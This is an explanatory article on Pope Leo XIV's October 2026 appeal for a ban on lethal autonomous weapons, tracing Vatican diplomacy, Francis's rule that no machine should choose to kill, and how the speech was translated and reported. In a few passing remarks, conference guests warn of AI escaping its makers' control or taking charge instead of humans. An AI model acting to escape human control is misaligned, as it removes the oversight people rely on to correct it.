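# Pope Leo XIV's October 2026 demand that AI never decide to take a human life

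## What happened at the Vatican on 30 October 2026?

On Friday 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV, head of the Catholic Church since May 2025, received a group of artificial intelligence researchers and church officials at the Vatican. In a short speech he offered them five considerations about the future of AI. The third was that people must never delegate certain decisions to machines, and here he urged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill their targets without a person making the choice. He also recalled the rule that no machine should ever choose to take a human life, which his predecessor, Pope Francis, had put to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, in June 2024.

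The demand combines a moral claim about which choices human beings must keep for themselves with a political appeal to particular states, which were due to discuss these weapons in Geneva about two weeks later.

### The meeting

Leo spoke in the Consistory Hall of the Apostolic Palace at an audience, a formal reception by the pope. He addressed participants in "The Future of AI", a conference for dialogue between the Vatican and scientists, organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's advisory body on bioethics. Pope John Paul II founded the academy in 1994, and most of its early work concerned medicine and the beginning and end of life. In the speech, which the Vatican published in Italian as Leo XIV's *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), the pope said that the academy was well aware of the challenges that arise wherever human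 dignity is under threat, an understanding of its work that includes AI.

The Associated Press, in *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026), reported that the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored the gathering with the academy. The institute is a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies and campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons. In 2015 it published an open letter in which thousands of AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Two years later it released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film about tiny drones that hunt down individuals, which campaigners showed to diplomats in Geneva. One of the sponsors had therefore long wanted much of what the pope asked for. That does not count against the argument, and the Holy See had taken up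 the question in its own diplomacy years earlier, but the meeting was not a neutral hearing on the merits of a ban.

The best-known guests came from the part of the AI field most worried about where the technology is going. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, a report from the American Catholic news site Catholic Culture, lists two of them: Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California at Berkeley who is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Members of the Vatican's Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together several dicasteries, or departments of the Church's central administration, to work on AI, also attended. According to the Associated Press, the gathering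 gave the commission a chance to talk with outside experts.

Some of that talking happened in private. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, wrote the next day in *Report from the Vatican* (Marcus, 2026) that a small group met just before the audience and heard from Tegmark, Russell and Valérie Pisano, of the Canadian AI institute Mila. Marcus then gave an improvised commentary. He agreed with many of the recommendations Tegmark had brought for what the commission might put forward. He also agreed with Russell that the industry's current path is untenable, and with Pisano that people too readily assume that path is inevitable. His account is sympathetic to the pope. He considers Leo the clearest thinker on AI among prominent world leaders and endorses all five of his points.

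Weapons were only part of the agenda, perhaps a small part. Participants raised a different worry in their statements to the press. In Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican's 'strong moral leadership' on AI*, Russell warns that the leading developers are trying to build superhuman machines while admitting a good chance that success would kill everyone. Tegmark objects to company heads who predict that AI will be in charge instead of humans. Archbishop Renzo Pegoraro, the academy's president, spoke more generally of keeping AI at the service of the human person. Like the pope's third point, these concerns are about people giving up control. But a machine that escapes its makers' control is a separate problem from a weapon that does exactly what a commander set it to do, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would address only the weapon.

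None of the guests named in these reports came from a defence ministry, an arms manufacturer or a leading AI company. Leo said at the start that he thought his listeners shared a certain unease about how AI was developing, and he was probably right. The audience gave him informed support but did not put the military case for such weapons to him.

### The Holy See and the weight of a pope's words

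A pope can address governments directly because states treat the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, as a sovereign body under international law. The Holy See is distinct from Vatican City, the small territory in Rome where it is based. It exchanges ambassadors with most countries, holds observer status at the United Nations and signs treaties in its own name. Its diplomats take part in international talks on autonomous weapons because it is a party to the convention under which those talks are held. It has no armed forces apart from a small guard, so supporters of a ban can say that it has no military interest to protect. Sceptics can answer that it would give up nothing if the ban came into force.

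Inside the Church, the weight of a papal statement depends largely on its form. An encyclical is a formal letter on doctrine or morals from a pope to bishops, all Catholics or a wider public. Fortune (2026) called it one of the most authoritative teaching documents a pope can issue, and JURIST's *Pope Leo XIV urges regulation of AI weapons*, from a legal news service, described it as authoritative guidance on Church doctrine as it bears on political, social or ethical questions. Pope Pius XII held in 1950 that when a pope uses such a letter to pass deliberate judgement on a disputed matter, theologians may no longer treat it as open. But an encyclical is not automatically infallible, and Catholic theologians commonly separate the moral principles in a papal text from practical judgements about how to apply them, on which believers have more room to disagree. A Catholic defence minister could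 accept that no machine should decide to kill and still doubt that a treaty is the best way to prevent it.

*Magnifica humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), Leo's first encyclical, is an 82-page letter on protecting the human person in the age of AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. In it he argues that governments should regulate AI firmly, that its makers should put the common good before profit, and that AI must be "disarmed", by which he means freed from armed, commercial and political contests for dominance.

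Leo XIV signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In that earlier letter, Leo XIII addressed the condition of industrial workers and began the modern series of papal documents on social questions. By choosing that date, Leo XIV placed AI alongside the factory system as a change that calls for a moral response from the Church. He also took part in the launch on 25 May, where the guests were more varied than in October. Catholic News Service's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* reports that Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said at the event that the laboratories need informed critics who will tell them when they are failing. Leo said that the Church had no technical answers to offer and did not want to displace experts.

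A speech to a visiting group ranks well below an encyclical. Popes give several such speeches in an ordinary week, and officials often help to draft them. The Second Vatican Council, the assembly of bishops that met from 1962 to 1965, told Catholics to weigh a pope's statements by the kind of document, how often he repeats the teaching, and the manner in which he speaks. The October speech is a modest kind of document, but repetition gives it more weight, because Leo was repeating Francis and referred throughout to numbered paragraphs of his own encyclical. The principle therefore rests on that encyclical, published in May. The speech added an appeal to particular governments at a particular moment, and neither document places any legal duty on a state.

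### Autonomous weapons, drones and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense has long used nearly the same definition. Diplomats call those that kill "lethal autonomous weapons."

People still play a large part in the use of such a weapon. Engineers design it and specify in software what counts as a target. A commander decides to launch it, and usually sets the area it will search and for how long. The weapon then compares what its sensors detect with the stored description, and attacks when the two match. The person who launched it may not know what it will strike, or exactly when or where. In the present debate, delegation means leaving a decision to a machine in this way, so that no person makes that particular choice.

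The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from around 1990, shows how this works. It is a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead. Soldiers launch it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences, and it circles there until it detects radar signals of a kind stored in its memory. It then dives into the source without anyone confirming the target. The Harpy is built to destroy equipment, though anyone standing beside the radar may die. It is far older than today's AI, so a weapon does not need modern AI to be autonomous. But modern AI widens the range of things a weapon can recognise, which now includes vehicles and human beings.

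A remotely piloted drone works differently, although news reports often treat the two as the same. The American MQ-9 Reaper has no one on board, but a crew on the ground, sometimes thousands of kilometres away, watches its video, chooses the target and fires the missile. Critics of drone warfare have raised moral questions about this distance for years, but a human still chooses the person or object to strike. An observer can tell very little about this from the airframe, because the same aircraft could select targets itself with different software.

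Militaries also use decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or flags people but leaves the formal decision to a person. The American armed forces, for example, use the Maven Smart System to combine satellite images, drone video and other data. The software marks objects that may be worth attacking, and an officer decides whether to strike them. Under the definition above, Maven is not an autonomous weapon because it does not carry out attacks, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not cover it. But an officer who has only a few seconds for each proposal, and no independent way to check it, may do little more than approve it. Human control here means that an informed person can decide on, limit and stop a use of force, and formal approval does not guarantee that.

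### The law of war and the Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but older rules already govern their use. Humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, and its best-known texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take practical precautions, such as checking what a target is. A radar is fairly easy to identify, but it is much harder to tell whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a farmer or a fighter trying to surrender. Whether a given number of civilian deaths would be excessive is a matter of judgement, which no sensor can measure. Humanitarian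 law applies only in armed conflict. Police work and border control fall mainly under human rights law, which sets stricter limits on killing.

States discuss new limits under the Conventional Weapons Convention, a 1980 UN treaty that restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members add a protocol for each type of weapon. Existing protocols cover landmines and incendiary weapons, and one from 1995 bans lasers designed to blind people. States agreed to that ban before any army had widely used such lasers, and campaigners often cite it as a model. The members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and later set up a formal group of experts. They decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. In return, the main military powers take part, including the United States, Russia and China.

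Leo spoke of Geneva when he did because the convention's review conference was due in the middle of November. *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*, a report from the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, linked his appeal to the meeting but called it the annual conference. Members hold a review conference about once every five years, and they had told their expert group to bring this one the results of several years' work on the possible elements of an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had also named 2026 as the year by which states should conclude a binding treaty. Leo's appeal reached diplomats about two weeks before they had to decide whether to begin negotiating rules, carry on talking or let the process lapse, a decision they would not have faced in an ordinary year.

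## What exactly did Leo XIV say, and what did the headlines make of it?

The address takes only a few minutes to read, and the Vatican posted it in Italian, English and Spanish. After a greeting, Leo recalled Francis's speech to the G7, said that he had tried to explore the same questions more deeply in his encyclical, and then set out his five considerations.

He began by saying that the future of AI is not fixed, so people are responsible for guiding it, changing it and, where necessary, refusing some of its uses. He then said that machines are tools, not persons, and opposed giving them rights or legal personality. Third, he said that certain decisions must never be delegated. Fourth, he said that intelligent technologies should serve the common good and benefit those who most need them. Last, he said that people already know many of the right ethical principles but lack the institutions,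 above all international ones, to put them into practice. He called this last challenge "perhaps" the most urgent, so he tentatively ranked it above weapons.

### Francis's rule and Leo's own sentence

The most widely repeated line, that no machine should choose to take a human life, comes from the introduction, not the third consideration. There Leo XIV attributes it to Francis, cites the 2024 speech, and adds that those words remain more timely than ever. That is a clear endorsement, so reports that Leo holds this view are correct. But he used different words when he went on to speak in his own voice.

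Leo opens the third consideration, which is four sentences long, with the general rule that certain decisions must never be delegated. He does not say who must not delegate them or to what, but given the setting, he almost certainly means machines. He then gives two examples, a list of suspects and a border-control database, and warns that a person whose name goes into either may become a mere piece of data. The decisions he means are those about human life, freedom and the use of force, which he says must always remain subject to effective, informed and responsible human control. He concludes that AI must be "disarmed" and that the states meeting in Geneva should take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

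Francis's rule covers only one kind of choice and allows no exceptions. Leo's sentence about control covers far more, including arrests, detention and nonlethal force, but it sounds less strict.

"Never delegate" and "keep under control" are different demands. If a commander sends a weapon to search a fixed area for an hour, watches its video and can call it off at any time, she has a good deal of control, but she has delegated the choice of whom to kill. A ban on delegation would forbid this, while a requirement of control, read loosely, would allow it. An officer who rushes through the proposals of decision-support software has delegated nothing on paper, so a ban on delegation alone would not stop him. A requirement of control would, because his control is neither informed nor effective.

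The difference also matters for force that is not aimed at people. Many warships carry automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than any sailor could react. Navies would have to switch these guns off if "never" applied to every use of force, but they could keep them if the requirement is control, provided that the crew decides when to turn them on and can turn them off again. Leo probably did not mean to forbid them. Control is the more workable standard for the broad class of decisions he lists.

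He wants both when it comes to killing. He ends his sentence about control by citing three paragraphs of his encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas* (Vatican, 2026). In the last, paragraph 200, he writes that the decision to use lethal force "cannot be delegated to opaque or automated ..." and must remain under human control. In paragraph 198 he rules out entrusting "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. The commander and the officer would therefore both fail his test if "the decision" means choosing this particular person. If it means the decision to launch the weapon, the commander made it herself. Leo does not say which he means.

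### "Controllo" and "oversight"

The English version of the address, which Catholic Culture quoted the next day, differs from the official Italian in ways that affect the argument.

| Official Italian | Literal sense | English version |
|---|---|---|
| *lista di soggetti sospetti* | list of suspects | target list |
| *controllo umano* | human control, or human checking | human oversight |
| *supervisione indipendente* | independent supervision | independent oversight |

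Leo may have spoken in English, but the evidence is weak. Zazoom's *Il Papa* (2026), an Italian aggregator's copy of the opening of the Vatican News report, has him calling Francis's words "più rilevanti" (more relevant), while the official Italian has "più attuali" (more timely). The difference suggests that two people translated the phrase from another language, and Leo is an American who was addressing an international group. If he spoke in English, his audience heard the word "oversight", and a translator chose "controllo".

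The word "controllo" alone doesn't settle the matter, because it can mean a check or inspection as well as control in the English sense. In the same paragraph, "controlli di frontiera" are border checks. But two paragraphs later, where Leo calls for independent oversight of AI by institutions, the Italian text uses "supervisione". The Italian therefore uses different words for a person's role in decisions about life or force and an outside body's supervision of an industry, while the English uses "oversight" for both.

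Oversight could mean one person watching a dozen armed drones choose their own targets, with a button to stop any of them. In its weakest sense, it could even mean a board that reviews the records after a strike. Control in the stricter sense would require someone who knows what the target is to decide on the attack before it happens. Leo's three adjectives bring oversight closer to control. "Effective" oversight excludes the board, because a review after the strike cannot help someone who is already dead. It does not clearly exclude the supervisor with the stop button, as long as she has the time and information to use it, and a government that wanted to keep such weapons could accept it on those terms. Diplomats know how much these nouns matter. Campaigners in Geneva have long asked for "meaningful human control", while American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

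There are two good reasons to think that Leo wants the stricter requirement, that a person make the choice. First, the paragraphs he cites are about control, and the Vatican's English translation of the encyclical uses that word, although it oddly calls the control "self-aware" where the address has "informed". Second, he says "for this reason" before he turns to the ban on weapons that select their own targets. The ban follows only if a person has to choose the targets, because if a supervisor with a stop button were enough, governments could require one instead.

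The difference between the Italian list of suspects and the English "target list" matters more for the scope of what he said than for the treaty. A list of suspects belongs to police work, so in Italian both of his examples concern policing and borders. Most English readers will take a "target list" to mean people an army plans to attack, which makes one of the two examples about war. Someone who knows only the English could easily miss how far the third consideration extends beyond war.

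### What he asked of states

Leo worded his request to governments mildly, saying that he "encouraged" them to take concrete steps towards a ban. He did not ask them to adopt one in November or by any other date, and he did not say whether it should come through the Conventional Weapons Convention or another treaty. Presumably opening negotiations would count as a concrete step and another few years of discussion on the same terms would not, though a diplomat could argue otherwise.

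In August, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes respect for humanitarian law, had made a firmer and more exact request in a joint statement. Silverman's Newsweek article, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (2026), quotes them urging states to negotiate "a legally binding instrument" and warning of a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They recalled their earlier call for "specific prohibitions and restrictions", which means forbidding some autonomous weapons and limiting how armies use the rest. Leo used a gentler verb, but his request was broader, since he spoke of banning lethal autonomous weapons as a class. He did not define the class, so it is unclear whether it includes the radar-hunting Harpy.

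He also went further than he had in his May encyclical, whose four paragraphs on weapons and AI do not call for a ban. There he asked for the most rigorous ethical constraints on the military use of AI, records that let investigators reconstruct how a decision was made, and a shared national and international framework to curb the arms race. A government could meet all of these requests with strict regulation. Francis had already called for a ban in 2024, but in October Leo put the idea to a named meeting that was about to take place.

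### What "disarmed" means

Leo put the word "disarmed" in quotation marks and cited paragraph 110 of the encyclical. In the speech, the word comes right after the point about life, freedom and force, and in the same sentence as the appeal to Geneva. A listener would naturally take it to mean removing AI from weapons.

In the encyclical, disarming AI means much more. Paragraph 110 is part of a discussion of who owns and governs AI, 87 paragraphs before the passage on weapons. Leo defines disarming AI there as "freeing it from the mentality of 'armed' competition". He writes that this competition is partly military but also "an economic and cognitive phenomenon", a race for more powerful algorithms and larger datasets in pursuit of geopolitical or commercial dominance. He does not explain "cognitive", but he probably means a contest over what people know and think, because just before this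 he worries that whoever controls AI will build a private moral outlook into it and shape what information people receive.

He draws several demands from this definition. Nobody should assume that technical power brings a right to govern. AI should be free of monopoly control and open to public debate, and different cultures should be able to make it their own. He considers regulation alone insufficient. He also clarifies that to disarm "does not mean rejecting technology, but preventing it from dominating humanity."

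Leo's remarks when he presented the encyclical on 25 May fit this wide reading. According to *Pope Leo XIV's encyclical demands AI be disarmed from power and war*, from the marketing trade site PPC Land, he chose the word "disarm" deliberately, because the moment called for language capable of "awakening consciences". *Disarm AI*, from Letters from Leo, a newsletter about his papacy, reports that he asked for AI to be freed from the logics that make it an instrument of "domination, exclusion or death". Only the last of these is plainly about weapons. Fox News' *Pope warns AI must be ‘disarmed’ to protect humanity* reports that he compared AI with nuclear energy, which must also serve everyone, and added that disarming is not enough unless governments and institutions also build something better. The comparison makes his meaning clearer, since a country can renounce the atomic bomb and keep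 its nuclear power stations. Leo also uses the verb for things other than weapons in paragraph 214 of the encyclical, where he asks people to "disarm words".

This leaves a gap in the October argument. The need for human control over force may well justify a ban on autonomous weapons, but it does not justify ending the commercial race for larger datasets. That requires a separate argument about concentrated power, which Leo makes at length in the encyclical but only touches on in the speech. States could also achieve either aim without the other. They could ban every autonomous weapon and leave most of paragraph 110 undone, and breaking up every AI monopoly would not necessarily stop armies from building weapons that select their own targets.

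### What the coverage kept and lost

The Vatican's own news service chose the moral rule for its Italian headline, which Zazoom reproduced. In English it reads, "The Pope: never delegate to AI the decision to end a human life". The headline combines "never delegate", from the speech's third consideration, with the decision to end a life, from the introduction, where Leo recalled Francis. The article's first paragraph clarifies the source by crediting Francis, and it also calls Church teaching on the point immovable, a word Leo did not use in the address. Zazoom's own summary, placed above the article, attributes the statement to "the Pope" and does not mention Francis.

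Valledaostaglocal.it's *Leone XIV* (2026), from a local news site in the Italian Alps, put almost the same headline in quotation marks, as Leo's own words. The official text contains no such sentence, though the quotation accurately reflects what he believes. The summary under the headline is otherwise good for its length, covering human control over decisions on life, freedom and force, the ban, shared rules and the fair distribution of benefits. According to Italian headlines, Leo had used similar language at a general audience on 16 September, when he warned against leaving to algorithms decisions that belong to human conscience. That warning is broader than the rule about killing and closer to what he argued in October.

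Other outlets preferred the short, striking word "disarmed". *Papa Leone XIV*, published on 2 November by the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, explained the word as meaning that nobody may use AI to develop autonomous weapons. That explanation covers only a fraction of paragraph 110, though a reader of the speech alone might well reach the same conclusion. The site also dropped the quotation marks that mark the word as a special term in the official text. It did print the sentence on control in full, and it gave the Geneva conference's name and dates (16 to 20 November), which many reports left out. The article does not mention Francis's rule.

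Newsweek focuses mainly on the weapons talks. Silverman quotes the whole appeal to states, including the concrete steps, and gives the August statement as background, so her readers get the clearest picture of what Leo wanted governments to do. Her opening paragraph says he insisted on "human control", but the quotation further down says "human oversight", and she doesn't mention the difference. She leaves out the wider definition of disarming and the two examples of suspects and borders, and mentions Francis only at the end. She also writes that Leo's principal concern was to preserve human responsibility in consequential decisions. This fairly describes the third consideration, but Leo had said the most urgent challenge was perhaps the lack of institutions.

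The Associated Press followed his ranking and led with the institutions, but left out his "perhaps". It reduced the third consideration to half a sentence saying that machines should not make life-or-death decisions, which omitted both freedom and force short of killing. It did not mention the word "disarmed", the Geneva meeting or the ban. Catholic Culture listed all five considerations and quoted the sentence on oversight, but it also omitted the appeal to states that came immediately after. A reader of either report would have learned that the pope objected to machines making certain decisions, but not that he had asked governments to act on weapons.

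## How did the Holy See arrive at this position?

Most of the argument Leo made in October came from Holy See diplomats, who had been making it to governments in Geneva since 2013, years before a pope took it up. By 2024 they were asking for more than he later did.

### The diplomats' case

The Holy See's earliest statement on autonomous weapons seems to be a speech by Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then its representative to the UN in Geneva, on 14 November 2013. The members of the Conventional Weapons Convention were considering whether to discuss these weapons, and he supported doing so. His main objection to the weapons, in *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (2013), was that a pre-programmed system cannot make moral judgements about life and death.

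Most of the speech was about remotely piloted drones. Tomasi asked who answers for an unlawful strike when the pilot is thousands of miles away, and whether starting a war becomes more attractive when one side faces little risk. He also doubted that keeping a person "in the loop" was enough. He argued that the people who decide need training, good information and enough time to reach a sound ethical decision. Leo asks for much the same thing when he calls for "effective, informed and responsible" control.

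Tomasi went further on 13 May 2014, at the first meeting of experts on these weapons. He asked whether machines programmed to obey humanitarian law could truly replace people in decisions over life and death, and replied, "The answer is no." According to the full text in Vatican Radio's *Archbishop Tomasi* (2014), he added that even a machine that complied with the law would be unacceptable, because no human being would be meaningfully involved in the decision. Better engineering could not meet this objection, though it might one day meet the one he raised in 2013, which concerned something machines could not do.

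He also gave practical reasons. He argued that nobody could properly answer for a machine's violations of the law, and that smaller states and armed groups would copy the weapons once large states had built them. He also said a government that lost no soldiers would face less political backlash at home for going to war. He cited the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting early, but he did not explicitly ask for a ban.

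The Holy See reached this position in stages. In April 2015, Tomasi told the experts that it would be wise to prohibit lethal robots that humans cannot effectively control (Vatican Radio, 2015). The Holy See's mission also produced a long ethics paper, reprinted in *The Humanization of Robots and the Robotization of the Human Person* (de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, 2021), a collection from a Catholic foundation in Geneva. The paper added an argument about prudence, which Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas understood as the ability to apply general rules well to a particular case. A judge or an officer must sometimes break the letter of a rule to keep its spirit, and the mission doubted that anyone could program a machine to do that. A year later, Tomasi's successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, presented a working paper whose title referred openly to "prohibition". Vatican Radio's *Permanent Observer*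 (2016) carried his speech under a headline about the "false security" such weapons bring.

The Holy See was less clear about which weapons it wanted to prohibit. In the collection's editorial, Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi of the Holy See's mission argued against the most autonomous machines, those that move, learn or rewrite their own programs without supervision. They did not oppose weapons "on which a human agent retains supervision". Dominique Lambert, the Belgian professor who wrote the collection's main study, considered a machine indirectly supervised if a person set the limits of the area where it could operate. By that definition, the Holy See might have accepted a weapon that chose its own targets inside an area a commander had marked out.

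By December 2021, the diplomats were disappointed that the expert group had made so little progress towards negotiating a binding treaty, as Zengarini (2021) reports in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*.

### Francis takes up the argument

Francis seems to have been the first pope to mention autonomous weapons publicly, in *The Future we want, the United Nations we need*, a video message to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2020. He mentioned them briefly, in a passage about distrust between states. Catholic News Agency's *In UN message, Pope Francis decries abortion and family breakdown* quotes him saying that these weapons "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare, detaching it further from human agency". Jurkovič used almost the same words in Geneva when he called for a ban on such weapons before they reached the battlefield, as Glatz reports in *Vatican official*.

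The borrowing is easier to trace in *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), the pope's annual message to governments and the public for the World Day of Peace on 1 January. Tomasi had said in 2014 that human moral reasoning is "more than simply a collection of algorithms", and Francis wrote that it is "more than a complex collection of algorithms". Francis also wrote that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible, and warned that terrorists might obtain them.

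However, he asked for less than his diplomats wanted. He called for "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight" of weapons, but not for a ban. He did appeal for a binding treaty in the message, but on artificial intelligence in general.

Six months later, on 14 June 2024, Francis became the first pope to take part in a G7 summit. In his speech, he called on leaders to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", beginning with a real commitment to greater human control. He then stated the rule that Leo repeated: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." That day he also met the leaders of the United States, Ukraine, India and Turkey, all of which build or use armed drones.

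The verb matters because Francis had distinguished between choosing and deciding earlier in the speech, *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He said that a machine makes a technical choice among several options, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. People can also decide, which takes practical wisdom about what is at stake. For most uses of AI, his view is roughly that a machine may choose as long as a person decides and people keep control over the machine's choices. But for killing he ruled out even the choice, so a commander who decides to launch a weapon and lets it pick the victim would break his rule.

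This helps with the question Leo left open in October, whether "the decision" means the launch or the selection of a particular person. Leo kept the word "choice" when he recalled the rule, but spoke of "decisions" in his own sentence about control. The strict reading of Leo's position is therefore easier to defend from Francis's words than from Leo's. But Francis may not have meant to be so exact, since he was speaking to politicians and the line is memorable partly because it is simple.

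Vatican diplomats now began to quote Pope Francis. On 26 August 2024 Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, opened his speech to the expert group with Francis's appeal to the G7 (*Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero*, 2024). He called for a binding treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons and, until states could agree on one, an immediate moratorium on their development and use (Catholic News World, *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I*, 2024).

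### From a speech to doctrine

In January 2025 the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on artificial and human intelligence that Francis had approved. It repeated his rule word for word and connected it with the Church's teaching on war. Catholic doctrine allows armed force only as a last resort in legitimate self-defence, and *Antiqua et nova* argued that weapons which make war easier to wage work against that principle. This gave a doctrinal basis to the practical point Tomasi had made in 2014.

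They also warned about scale. They wrote that it is "a small step" from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and cited the fear of some AI researchers that such technology poses an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity. They did not explain why the step is small. An army could perhaps cause such destruction by launching thousands of cheap autonomous weapons at once, but the danger would come from their number as much as their autonomy. In the next paragraph, they called deliberate misuse by people the more immediate concern.

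The Holy See also pressed governments directly. Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI* reports that Archbishop Paul Gallagher, in effect the Vatican's foreign minister, asked the UN Security Council for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Holy See repeated the request at the Conference on Disarmament, a permanent UN forum in Geneva that is separate from the talks on autonomous weapons. The United States was moving in the opposite direction. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reported the appeal alongside a memo on AI that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had circulated the month before, as part of a policy of acceleration that includes developing autonomous weapons.

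The Holy See's diplomats had also backed the UN secretary-general's goal of a treaty by 2026, in a statement that described the weapons to be prohibited as those "that operate without human control or supervision". Such a ban would not cover weapons that humans supervise but do not control, so the limit that Abi Ghanem and Saldi had described remained. Francis's rule makes no exception for supervised weapons.

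### Leo XIV in 2026

Leo began speaking about the subject in earnest in May. On the 14th, the day before he signed his encyclical, he told students and academics at Rome's Sapienza University that AI must not "remove responsibility from human choices" in war. He named Ukraine, Gaza, Lebanon and Iran, according to the National Catholic Reporter's *Pope Leo warns against AI war, tells students they are not algorithm* (2026).

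At the launch of the encyclical on 25 May, Leo said his conviction that AI must be disarmed grew out of what he had heard (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026). "Very troubling voices" had reached him about increasingly autonomous weapons that are "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". He had also heard of algorithms that use prejudiced data to block people's access to healthcare, jobs and security. He did not say who had spoken to him about weapons, or which weapons they meant. His remarks explain his motives but are not evidence of what such weapons can do.

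Leo took up the last-resort argument in the encyclical. Angelus News quotes him as saying that autonomous weapons make war "more 'feasible' and less subject to human control".

By late summer he was describing delegation to machines as already under way. On 28 August he told the International Institute of Administrative Sciences, a public administration body, that a serious problem today is "the fact that decisions concerning human life are being entrusted to machines". He also asked whether people would be able to control these machines in future. Catholic Culture's *Pope applauds institute's attention to AI* quotes no example of such a decision. Given the audience, he may have been thinking of hospitals and welfare offices as well as armies.

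His address to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences on 24 September was milder. He said that autonomous weapons may bring new dangers to peace when states develop or deploy them "without adequate safeguards and human oversight". Taken alone, this implies that weapons with proper safeguards might be acceptable, which is close to what governments opposed to a ban argue. But the remark was half a sentence in *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2026), a speech mostly about science and climate change, and he was probably not setting out a policy on weapons. Still, he appealed for a ban only five weeks later, so his language did not grow steadily firmer through the year.

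### What Leo changed

Leo kept the principle that Tomasi had stated in 2014 and Francis had made memorable ten years later. Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026) describes the encyclical as building on the Church's "long-held position". The organisation has campaigned for years for a treaty against these weapons, so it has an interest in stressing that continuity, but the documents support the claim. The USCCB, the conference of Catholic bishops in the United States, calls Leo's approach "a new framework". That description fits his list of requirements, which begins with a clear chain of responsibility leading to a human person, better than it fits the principle itself.

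The largest change from Francis to Leo is in the authority of the documents. Francis set out his position in an annual message, a speech and a note from two Vatican departments. Leo put the requirement of human control over lethal force into an encyclical, which ranks above all three. The call for a ban still appears only in lower-ranking documents.

Leo also widened the scope by bringing weapons and certain other uses of AI under one standard. Francis had already worried about algorithms that help decide asylum claims, and he told the G7 that software used in deciding whether prisoners could serve their sentences at home risked giving a machine the last word on a person's future. But he discussed those cases separately from weapons and reserved his absolute rule for killing.

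The record on urgency is mixed. Leo directed his appeal to a meeting that Guterres and Spoljaric, in the August statement that Silverman quotes, had called "the clearest path available" to negotiations. But he did not call for the moratorium that his own diplomats had requested as recently as February.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

At the May launch, Leo said that the Church had long worked for nuclear disarmament and that AI needs disarming "in a similar sense". The Church reached its present view of nuclear weapons slowly. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the UN that nuclear deterrence could still be morally acceptable as a step towards disarmament, and the American bishops accepted it on strict conditions the following year. Francis ended that tolerance. In Hiroshima in 2019 he called even possessing nuclear weapons immoral, and in his 2020 message to the UN he said that deterrence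 "creates an ethos of fear", as the Daily Herald (2020) reported.

Leo has kept to this. Maryann Cusimano Love, a political scientist at the Catholic University of America who advises the Holy See's UN mission, finds "no daylight" between the two popes on deterrence. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) she dismisses the American bishops' letter as lower-level teaching that is now outdated. Her assessment is fair but incomplete, because John Paul II had taken a view similar to the bishops', so the older position was not held only by the American church.

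The Holy See tried to act sooner on autonomous weapons. Its diplomats asked for a prohibition before such weapons were common, so the Church did not spend decades tolerating an existing arsenal, as it had before.

The comparison is limited because the Church objects to the two kinds of weapon for different reasons. It condemns nuclear weapons mainly because they kill civilians in enormous numbers. A nuclear strike that a president ordered after careful thought could satisfy Leo's demand for human control, but it would still be a terrible crime. The objection to autonomous weapons is about who or what decides to kill, and it would apply even if the weapon killed one enemy soldier and harmed nobody else.

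The argument about deterrence does not apply well to autonomous weapons either. Governments defend nuclear weapons by saying they keep them so that they never have to use them. Armies want autonomous weapons mainly for use, because they are fast and cheap and save soldiers' lives, so critics have to answer a different argument.

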